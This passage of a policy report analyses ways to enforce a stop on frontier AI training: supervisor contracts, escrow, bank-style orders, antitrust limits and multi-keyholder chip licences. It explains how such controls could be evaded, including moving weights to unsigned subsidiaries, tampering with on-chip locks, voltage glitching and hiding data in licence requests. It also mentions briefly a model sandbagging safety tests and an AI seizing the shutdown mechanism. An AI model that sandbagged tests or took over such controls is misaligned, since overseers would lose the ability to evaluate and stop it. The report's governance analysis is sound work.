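When someone breaks a contract, a court usually awards damages, enough money to put the other side where it would have been if the promise had been kept. A nonprofit supervisor loses almost no money when a developer trains a model against its orders, so the court might award it only a dollar. It would need an injunction, as the lender with a safety certificate did. A developer that defied an injunction would be in contempt of court, and a judge could fine it daily or jail the executives responsible. Delaware judges often accept a clause stating that money would not repair the harm, though others treat it only as evidence.

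The parties could agree in advance on an arbitrator who must rule within, say, two days. If the developer ignored the ruling, the supervisor would still have to ask a court to enforce it. The training run would continue in the meantime, unless someone other than the developer could switch off the chips.

A developer might find it easier to leave the contract than to break it. With a 30-day notice period, a company stopped on day 40 could give notice that day and lawfully resume training on day 70. A one-year notice period, with existing stops still in force after the developer leaves, would remove most of the incentive to leave. The company might also move its weights and researchers into a new subsidiary that never signed. To prevent this, the contract should cover every company in the group, wherever its chips are, and forbid the developer from transferring weights or computing leases to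 anyone who has not accepted the same terms. If the developer went bankrupt, however, American law might let it reject the contract and leave the supervisor with a nearly worthless claim for damages.

Developers could put money in escrow, where a neutral third party holds it and pays it out under agreed conditions. The deposit would have to exceed what the developer would gain from a breach. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67 billion a year. If a forbidden model raised that by 10% for one year, it would bring in an extra $6.7 billion before costs. Losing a $1 billion deposit would then be a small price for ignoring the supervisor. A $10 billion deposit would probably deter the company, despite its large cash reserves.

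Courts refuse to enforce penalties, and they might treat the forfeiture of a $10 billion deposit as one if the supervisor had lost nothing. The other developers could join the contract with a right to sue, since they could lose customers to a competitor that breaks a common limit. Their losses would be real and hard to calculate, which is when courts are most willing to accept a sum fixed in advance. Another approach is to return the deposit in instalments, each conditional on a certificate from the supervisor. A developer that broke the limit would then fail to earn back its money instead of paying a fine, though a judge might still treat this as a penalty.

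Holding back some of the computing time works less well. If a third party controlled 20,000 of the example run's 100,000 chips, the developer could carry on with the rest and finish in 181 days instead of 145. The power to stop would be much more effective if the cloud provider joined the contract and promised to disconnect the whole cluster when the supervisor gives notice. The provider would not have to assess the model, and the stop would not have to wait for a court. If the developer owns its data centres, the supervisor would still depend on the company's own switch or a court order.

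### What bank supervisors can do

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Rosenbacke and colleagues identify three features of bank supervision that the evaluators' arrangement lacks. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay after a disagreement. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows what comes next. The supervisor can also freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw the bank's licence.

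American law gives bank regulators an emergency power that would suit an AI supervisor. They can issue a temporary order that takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to set it aside. They can also stop a bank from growing. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from exceeding its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it fixed the management failures behind a series of scandals. The cap lasted until June 2025. The bank kept serving its customers during that time, much as a developer could keep selling its existing models while a supervisor froze its training compute.

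Switzerland's experience with Credit Suisse shows why the steps in between matter. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, inspected the bank 108 times between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 problems that needed action, including 113 it rated as high or critical risks. It opened formal proceedings, restricted some of the bank's business and demanded changes, but it never used its strongest power, withdrawing the bank's licence. In March 2023, customers' withdrawals brought the bank close to failure, and the government arranged its sale to a competitor, UBS, over a weekend.

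FINMA had good reason to hesitate, because withdrawing the licence might have set off the collapse it wanted to prevent. It also had no power to fine the bank. It later asked for that power, and for rules that would make individual managers responsible. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry nevertheless criticised FINMA for relaxing Credit Suisse's capital requirements in 2017.

An AI supervisor might use its power to stop more readily than a bank regulator, because stopping a training run is far less destructive than closing a bank. The developer keeps its saved weights and can resume. But FINMA knew about most of the bank's problems and had years to act, and more information would not have helped because it was afraid to act on what it knew. An AI supervisor would come under similar pressure if the developer's lenders and shareholders were counting on the next model.

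Banks accepted supervision by contract before governments imposed it. In the nineteenth century, the New York Clearing House examined its member banks when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. The threat worked because expulsion damaged a bank's reputation and made it harder to settle payments with other banks. A club of AI developers has nothing comparable to withhold unless cloud providers, insurers or customers agree to deal only with members.

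### Private regulators, Californian bills and the White House Accord

Governments could also leave supervision to private firms but decide which firms may do it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). In a regulatory market, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate. It licenses private regulators that develop ways to achieve them, and every AI company must hire one. The regulators compete, and the government can suspend or revoke the licence of any that does a poor job.

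A private regulator would have whatever authority the government gave it. If a law required its approval before a large training run, it could veto the run, but the developer could then hire a more lenient regulator. Banks have switched regulators in this way. Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, changed federal regulators in 2007, and Congress later abolished the one it chose. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, points to credit-rating agencies, which gave top grades to risky mortgage securities while collecting fees from the banks that sold them. He prefers something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

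Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to remove lax regulators. That should work for frequent accidents, because officials can compare the records of each regulator's customers. It works badly for a catastrophe that may happen once or never, because a careless regulator would have the same clean record as a careful one until the catastrophe happened. A government could reduce developers' shopping for lenient regulators by assigning regulators to them, but that would remove much of the competition that is supposed to improve regulators.

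California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version of the idea. The state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have a stronger defence if someone sued it over an injury or property damage. If an organisation withdrew its certificate, the developer would lose that defence but could still train whatever it liked. The loss would affect the developer only if someone sued it over such harm.

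AB 1405, a bill by California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain AI audits and would let people report auditors for misconduct. This might make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly auditor, but it would give the auditor no power over the developer.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI went somewhat further in public when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic says they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's report on the signing describes it as legally unenforceable. A developer that ignored its auditor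 would break a promise to the president, who might respond, but the auditor could not stop a training run.

| Arrangement | Status | Strongest step against a training run |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | In use | Publish a critical report |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Give the company a critical audit |
| AB 1405 | California bill | None, since it regulates auditors |
| SB 813 | California bill | Withdraw a certificate that helps in court |
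| Regulatory market | Proposal | Refuse approval, if a law requires it |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor | Proposal | Order the developer to stop under a contract |

### When a joint slowdown breaks competition law

As a second step, Amodei proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. According to Infobae, he wants the American government to exempt competitors from antitrust law so that they can discuss such an agreement.

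Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output almost automatically, but they judge most joint safety standards by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A shared method for testing models would probably be lawful if each developer remained free to decide what to train. A promise by five developers not to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP for a year would be much riskier, because it would directly reduce or delay the products available to customers.

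A safety motive might not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers who said that racing each other made AI unsafe would be making a very similar argument. They could reply that they were limiting a hazardous activity, not protecting their prices, but they would still risk serious penalties. Companies can be fined up to $100 million, and sometimes more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

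European law is even more explicit. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements to limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. An agreement between AI developers would differ in that the technology held back might endanger the public rather than protect it. Article 101 exempts agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but only if the restrictions are indispensable and leave enough competition.

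A developer that accepts a supervisor on its own makes no agreement with its competitors, but the entry-into-force clause in the supervisor's contract makes each signature depend on the others. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found an antitrust conspiracy among film distributors that had accepted the same proposal, each knowing that the others had received it and that the plan needed all of them. The clause that protects the first developer from its competitors could therefore be the best evidence against all of them. Giving competitors the right to enforce one another's promises would add to the problem.

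The Justice Department could tell developers in a business review letter that it does not intend to challenge their plan. Such letters reassure companies, but they don't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the department could still challenge the plan later. Another law reduces the damages that research ventures and standards bodies face if they register with the government. The law generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict what each member researches separately, which is the purpose of a slowdown.

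The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose, and officials must supervise the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic. An administration could try to use Section 708 for AI if it was willing to argue that a slower pace served national defence.

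Congress could also pass a narrow exemption for agreements that an agency has approved, with an end date and a ban on discussing prices or customers. Without these conditions, large developers might set a threshold that suited them and kept smaller ones out. If Congress or an authorised agency imposed the limit, developers would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement. American antitrust law generally lets companies lobby together for such a rule. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, so developers that sell in Europe would still have to comply with Article 101.

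## Chips that run only with several parties' approval

A supervisor can order a developer to stop training, but if the developer owns its data centres, the order works only if the company shuts down the training itself or a court enforces it. Chip designers could instead put a switch inside the chips. Sastry and colleagues describe a system in which several parties hold digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large training runs, and the chips start a run only after all of them have signed it with their secret cryptographic keys. These keyholders could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the proposal speculative and think only extreme circumstances might justify it.

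The precedent for these chips is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until more than one authorised person unlocks it. The comparison supports the principle that no one should be able to take a very dangerous step alone, but AI chips are harder to govern this way. A training cluster has to stay unlocked for months, whereas nuclear weapons are locked almost all the time. Keeping the cluster unlocked also requires the consent of organisations that may disagree about the risks or compete with each other, while the people who can unlock a nuclear weapon serve one government.

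### From job description to expired licence

The published designs leave much of the procedure unspecified, but together they suggest six steps. Suppose five keyholders oversee the example run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips that are as fast as H100s but have built-in locks.

1. The developer describes the job, including its code, starting weights and planned compute, and attaches the kind of safety case that Belfield proposes.
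2. It sends the description to the keyholders, together with new random numbers, called nonces, from the chips.
3. Each keyholder that approves the run uses its secret key to sign a licence for those nonces.
4. The developer collects the signatures and loads the licence onto the chips.
5. Each chip checks the signatures against the keyholders' public keys, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. If enough signatures are valid, the chip gets an allowance of, say, 14 days' computing.
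6. Before the allowance runs out, the developer reports its latest test results and asks for another licence. If too few keyholders sign, the chips stop once they have used up the rest.

The nonces prevent the developer from reusing a licence. At 40% utilisation, each licence would cover about 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP, so the run would need eleven licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such a licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the arrangement a pause button, because it lets governments halt training even after the chips are in the developer's building.

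Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip, and so could block a message telling it to stop. Requiring a licence to keep running avoids this problem, because a developer that cuts the connection also blocks new licences, and its chips stop when the current ones run out.

The disadvantage is that keyholders can't stop training immediately. If they changed their minds just after signing, the developer could still train for 14 days, using more than twice GPT-4's total training compute. Daily licences would reduce this to about 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, but the keyholders would have to sign every day for almost five months. OpenAI's Control Room, by comparison, can stop a job in 35 seconds. Licences are therefore better suited to keeping a developer from training a more capable model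 than to stopping agents that are already attacking another company.

The allowance also needs an expiry date. If a chip counted only operations, a developer could leave it idle for a month and then use the allowance even if the keyholders no longer approved. The chip would need a reliable clock to prevent this.

### Three designs for the lock

The first design, from Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the whole chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each also has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls with every operation. While the allowance is zero, the block doesn't perform its function, and the chip's results are useless.

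Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, so each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough, because protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage also takes up space. Even if each block were four times as large, they would use only 2%. The extra design work may be a bigger obstacle than the space.

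The lock is hard to break because there are so many blocks. Someone with the right laboratory equipment can edit a chip's circuits, but would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. On 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that would mean at least 50 million tiny edits. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with $1 billion to spend, and treats a government attacking its own chips as a harder case.

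Petrie's basic design licenses a chip rather than a particular job, so the blocks cannot distinguish training a model from answering customers' questions. If the keyholders refused a licence, both would stop. Petrie leaves licences for specific jobs, and approval by several parties, to future work.

The second design, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), can be more selective. It seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a simpler computer, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect all the data and instructions going in and out. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

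The guarantee processors could count the compute behind a whole model. Each would attach a signed receipt to its intermediate results, recording how much computation went into them, and the next processor would add its own. The processors could then block a training run that exceeded its approved total while leaving other work alone. They could also require particular runs to have a licence signed by all or most of a group of governments.

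In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) roughly guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from the top. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 5% on 100,000 chips would be $150 million, about a month's rent for the example cluster. Ansari points out that a single flaw in the guarantee processor could defeat the lock, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the chip.

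Ansari summarises a third design, described by the policy institute RAND, in which a chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance when its offline licence expires. The licence is called offline because the chip can check it without a permanent connection to the issuer. The scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks extra features on processors.

At 1% of normal speed, the example run would take about 40 years. But a developer with one million unlicensed H100-equivalents could still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 289 days at that speed, so a complete shutdown would be safer at that scale.

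Ansari suggests that regulators could start with the counters already in H100s where companies cooperate, and use sealed guarantee processors for agreements between states that do not trust each other. Breakable locks would be enough if breaking them cost a company more than obeying or left evidence that inspectors could find.

### How soon the chips could be ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. Approval by several parties was rated speculative, the lowest of the four levels, and Ansari found no prototype. Nobody had settled how to manage the keys, who would choose the keyholders, what to do if a keyholder did not answer, or how long the approvals would delay a run. Off-switches and flexHEG were rated one level higher, as requiring R&D, but nobody had made either kind of chip or tested it against physical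 attacks.

The estimate Ansari cites for tamper-resistant meters, five and a half to eight years until they are widespread, applies to on-chip locks too. If chip companies had started in April 2026, the locks would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne give a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until locked chips replace older ones in frontier training. They had hoped for deployment by 2027, before developers finished their largest data centres.

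Lawmakers have focused more on where chips are than on who approves their use. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have location verification, which is much easier to build than a multi-party approval system. A trusted server sends the chip a request and times the reply. Because the signal cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years. Location verification could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip abroad, but not what the chip was being used to train.

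Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding a licence check to chips already in use by changing their firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. It estimates that this could take less than a year and says the H100 appears to have the necessary security features. But the manufacturer would have to sign the new firmware, and owners would have to install it. An attacker with physical access might also get past the check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

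Engineers could also add locks outside the chip, for example by replacing the network card that connects it to the rest of the cluster. This would be faster than redesigning the chip, but an attacker might find the lock easier to disconnect.

Until most of a developer's chips have locks, keyholders can't be sure of stopping a training run. If a developer had a million H100-equivalents and half were older chips without locks, it could do the example run on the unlocked half in 29 days, even if the keyholders refused. Unlocked chips become less useful as newer ones replace them, which Petrie and Aarne expect to take 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation's launch. Until then, keyholders would also need an inventory of the old chips and inspectors to check how the developer used them.

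### How many keyholders should have to agree

Suppose each of five keyholders wrongly approves a dangerous run 20% of the time and wrongly refuses a safe one 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If all five must sign, a dangerous run passes only if every keyholder makes the same mistake, and a safe run passes only if none of them makes a mistake:

- Dangerous runs approved: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%.
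- Safe runs blocked: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

If three signatures are enough, a dangerous run passes when three, four or five keyholders wrongly approve it. There are ten ways to choose three keyholders out of five and five ways to choose four:

- Dangerous runs approved: (10 × 0.2³ × 0.8²) + (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%.
- Safe runs blocked: (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%.

Requiring unanimity lets through far fewer dangerous runs than relying on a single keyholder, but blocks about four times as many safe ones. The three-of-five rule improves on a single keyholder in both respects. The next table adds a four-of-five rule and shows what happens if someone has undue influence over the keyholders.

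| Signatures needed | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs blocked | Dangerous runs approved if two keyholders always sign | Safe runs blocked if one keyholder never signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 5.8% | 0.9% | 49% | 5.2% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 8.1% | 10% | 34% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 41% | 0.8% | 100% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous runs are and how much harm they do. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposed runs are dangerous. Requiring five signatures instead of four would then block about 325 more safe runs and stop 0.064 more dangerous ones, or roughly 5,000 safe runs for each dangerous one. If each mistaken refusal delayed the developer by 30 days and cost it $144 million in idle rent, the fifth signature would be justified only if a dangerous run did more than about $730 billion of damage on average. A frontier model could conceivably do that much damage,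 but requiring a fifth signature to prevent ordinary accidents would be a poor rule.

Renewals make unanimity much more likely to interrupt a safe run. The example run needs eleven licences. If the keyholders judged each one afresh, with the same error rates, a safe run would have a 0.3% chance of finishing without interruption under unanimity, compared with 91% if three of five signatures were enough. In practice, a keyholder that approved the first licence would usually approve the second, so the real difference would be smaller. Still, it would make sense to require more signatures to start a run than to continue it.

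The keyholders' judgments are probably less independent than this assumes. All five might rely on the same safety test, which the developer itself might have designed. Suppose that in half of all cases they all follow one shared test with the same error rates as a single keyholder, and in the other half they judge independently. Requiring unanimity would then let through 10% of dangerous runs, about 300 times as many as with full independence, and requiring three of five approvals would let through 13%. Adding more keyholders would hardly help, because whenever the shared test was wrong, they would all rely on the same wrong result.

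Political pressure can also undermine keyholders' independence, as the last two columns of the table show. If a government that wanted a run to go ahead controlled two keyholders, a mistake by one of the other three would be enough to approve a dangerous run under the three-of-five rule. Requiring unanimity would protect much better against that government, but it would let a single hostile keyholder block every run. Keyholders could protect their independence by running their own tests, taking their funding from different sources and committing to a vote before they see anyone else's.

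### Silence, deadlock and stolen keys

A chip eventually stops if a required signature is missing, whether the keyholder has refused to sign, lost its internet connection or gone bankrupt. If each of five keyholders were independently unavailable 5% of the time, at least one would be missing 23% of the time, so a rule requiring all five signatures would often fail even when everyone approved. A rule requiring any three would fail only about 0.1% of the time. Petrie suggests licences that last several days, to give the parties time to restore contact, and emergency routes such as a satellite link or a courier carrying a storage device.

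Deadlock is harder to solve because it may be deliberate. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider deadlock over updates to the rules that chips enforce. Under their basic plan, every approver must sign each new set of rules, which expires after perhaps three months. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states. If they can't agree on the next set, a majority can extend the current one. Without this option, one approver could threaten to shut down everyone's chips until the others gave in. It would have even more power if it had secretly disabled the locks on its own chips, because they would keep running while everyone else's stopped.

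If a single approver could extend the rules, it could publicly agree to stricter ones and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, any two could force concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that a keyholder's own signing device could number every approval, which might make secret extensions impossible, but they leave the details to further research.

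They also consider accepting deadlock. If AI development could endanger everyone, perhaps it should stop whenever a major party objects. Deadlock would be much easier to tolerate if it stopped only the chips used for research and development, and not those that serve customers. But it would favour whichever keyholder was happiest for research to stop.

A thief with enough keys could approve any run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that someone might also forge licences to get more computing time. Under a three-of-five rule, a thief would need three keys, and keyholders could store theirs in specialised secure hardware. Petrie also suggests giving different batches of chips different keys to limit the damage from any one theft.

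Losing a key can be as serious as having it stolen. Petrie's blocks have the public keys wired into their circuits, so nobody could replace a lost key on existing chips. If the chips required all five keys, and each key had a 2% chance per year of being lost for good, the chips would have a 9.6% chance per year of being permanently disabled. Keeping backups in several places would reduce this risk but make theft easier. FlexHEG devices could accept replacement keys through an update if enough of the other keyholders approved it.

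### What the keyholders would have to know

To judge a run, keyholders need to know what the developer plans to train, how, and with what safeguards, all of which competitors would also like to know. If each of five keyholders had ten reviewers, 50 people outside the company would see plans that it might show to only a few of its own staff. Sastry and colleagues therefore want to carefully limit what keyholders receive. They also suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it.

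FlexHEG could help a developer prove simple claims, such as that a model's training stayed below a certain number of FLOP, without disclosing the exact figure. The device could also run a safety test on the model and reveal only the score, without showing the weights to the keyholders or the questions to the developer. But a keyholder usually needs more than a score. If the model had learned to perform badly on the test, the score would be misleading even if the device reported it accurately.

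The description also has to match what the chips run. The developer could include a cryptographic fingerprint of its code, and the guarantee processor could check that the chips' code matches it. But changing a single line would change the fingerprint, and engineers often fix errors or adjust settings during a long run. Keyholders would have to either approve every change or sign a looser licence, such as one that limits total compute and lists permitted methods. A looser licence would let the engineers work normally, but it would also give the developer more room to train something the keyholders had not expected.

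A chip can also detect only the computation, not its purpose. As Petrie, Aarne and colleagues note, a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Keyholders who cared about the difference would need evidence from outside the chip, such as interviews or inspections.

Even the licence requests could worry some developers. Petrie estimates that the nonces would take up about 10 kilobytes, presumably for each chip. For the example cluster, each request would send about a gigabyte of random-looking data out of the building, and someone could hide stolen information in it. That risk would especially worry operators who keep their clusters disconnected from the internet for security.

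### Who could switch off whom

An off-switch in every advanced AI chip would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. A government could use it to punish a company it disliked or disable another country's data centres. Sastry and colleagues add that criminals, or even an AI system acting against human wishes, might take over the mechanism and shut down computers that people depend on. They recommend considering remote shutdown only for a narrow set of cases where the expected harm is extremely high.

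The main reply to this objection is to share the keys, so that no government or company can act alone. But which abuse this prevents depends on the voting rule. If every keyholder must sign, none can approve a dangerous run alone, but each can shut down everybody's chips by refusing. If any one signature is enough, the chips stop only when all the keyholders refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest this second rule for ordinary operating licences, because disabling anyone's chips would then take a consensus among major states. However, it would do little to prevent a dangerous run, since a developer would need only one friendly government. With five keyholders and the error rates above, 67% of dangerous runs would get at least one signature.

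A three-of-five rule is a compromise that requires three keyholders to cooperate to approve or block a run. Sastry and colleagues are still wary of vetoes in general, because giving many parties the power to block a decision can also obstruct progress they all want. Rules that apply to everyone would be harder to abuse than licences for particular companies, but they could still be abused. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a majority voting to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country.

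Designers could also let chips do some computing without the keyholders' approval. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a baseline of uses that a chip would always allow. It might include any work on a small cluster and running models that authorities had already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic model even if the keyholders stopped cooperating. But the baseline would be technically difficult to build, and any loophole might be permanent because nobody could reliably force owners to update it. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous later.

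Governments would still have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie propose open designs, inspectors in the factories and destructive tests on a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one if 1,000 had been sabotaged, and would almost certainly catch one if 10,000 had. Two rival blocs could also each build a guarantee processor, so that a chip would run only with approval from both. The extra cost might rise from 5% to 10%, but neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor.

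None of this removes the problem of sovereignty, because a state that installs locked chips depends on foreign keyholders for a resource its economy and armed forces may need. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which proposals for AI often cite as a model, inspects nuclear facilities with governments' consent and cannot switch them off remotely. A major state would probably insist on its own veto, as Aarne and Petrie expect. But if every major state has a veto, the system again requires unanimous approval and can deadlock. Smaller states might have to share one vote or accept decisions made by others.

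Suspicion of hidden switches is already affecting the chip trade. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, including possible backdoors. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. To put locks in the chips that most developers buy, keyholders would need Nvidia's cooperation, or a law that compelled it, and buyers willing to accept the locks. A state that feared losing access could invest in its own chips without locks, and the keyholders would have no control over what it trained on them.

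## What control over compute does not reach

Even if every AI chip had a lock, the keyholders would control only how much computation developers could use, and developers need less of it each year to reach any given level of ability. Developers can also improve a finished model without another very large run, spread a run over many sites, or move to a country with looser rules. These limits apply to licences, loan conditions and supervisors' contracts as much as to chip locks.

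### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better algorithms and training data let developers build an equally capable model with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C/gᵗ FLOP after t years. At g = 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP after two years, just above the EU's threshold.

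Nobody knows g precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months. That puts g at about 2.7, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6.

Other estimates are much higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, collects figures whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which gets 16 or 60 depending on how the author averages the same data.

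The choice of g makes a large difference. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which costs about $139 million in rent at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. The table assumes the rent per chip stays the same.

| Yearly factor g | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Rent after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5×10²⁵ | 2.5×10²⁵ | $35 million |
| 3 | 3.3×10²⁵ | 1.1×10²⁵ | $15 million |
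| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | $1.4 million |
| 60 | 1.7×10²⁴ | 2.8×10²² | $39,000 |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast. MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers match a capability that a leading model already has, which is probably easier than reaching a new one. The data are also poor, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon master the tests that researchers use to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median near 10, but describes its method as quite unreliable.

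Some of the measured progress may also come from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that save more compute in larger runs. If so, a cap on training compute would also slow g, because developers could not reach the scale at which such innovations help most. But, as Epoch AI points out, the paper extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments of at most 10¹⁸, so a regulator should not rely on a cap to slow g.

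### Why the largest developers still come first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer that spends the same amount gets a better model. Both effects help all developers, so those with the most compute stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first.

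Suppose a leading developer can afford a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP and a smaller one can afford a hundredth of that. The smaller developer would need 4.2 years to match the leader's present model at g = 3, or two years at g = 10, and by then the leader would have a more advanced model. A regulator with a veto over only the largest runs could therefore examine a dangerous capability years before it became widely affordable, and use the time to prepare defences.

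Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to greater training compute. But the compute needed to reach a modest test score fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when they included smaller ones. Their data end in early 2025, and Epoch AI notes a later year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

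Pilz and colleagues' argument supports monitoring the leading developers more than stopping them. If a veto holds the leader at its present model, the smaller developer catches up. Capabilities can also keep growing under a fixed compute cap. If training efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a developer limited to 10²⁶ FLOP could in two years build what would take 9×10²⁶ FLOP today. Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of the largest developers to address the worst risks only "for a time". They add that a developer can irreversibly end its own head start by publishing its weights.

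The usual fix is a threshold that regulators can adjust. They would have to divide it by g every year to keep covering the same capability. In practice, most of the pressure is to raise it. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they cover only a few frontier systems, and Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI Act allows such changes but has no formula for them.

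A threshold high enough to spare smaller developers cannot also be low enough to keep dangerous models covered. At g = 3, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ in just over four years. A run of that size costs about $1.4 million, so universities and many small companies would need permission to train. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues treat the threshold only as a screening tool, as De Mooy does, and want regulators to have a way to update it. Using it only for screening would make a low threshold more bearable, because most developers who crossed it would face a quick check rather than a long wait for a licence.

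### Capability gained outside the largest run

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without any single run reaching the threshold. Counting every run that goes into a model closes this gap, but does not cover capabilities that come from another company's model or from computation after training.

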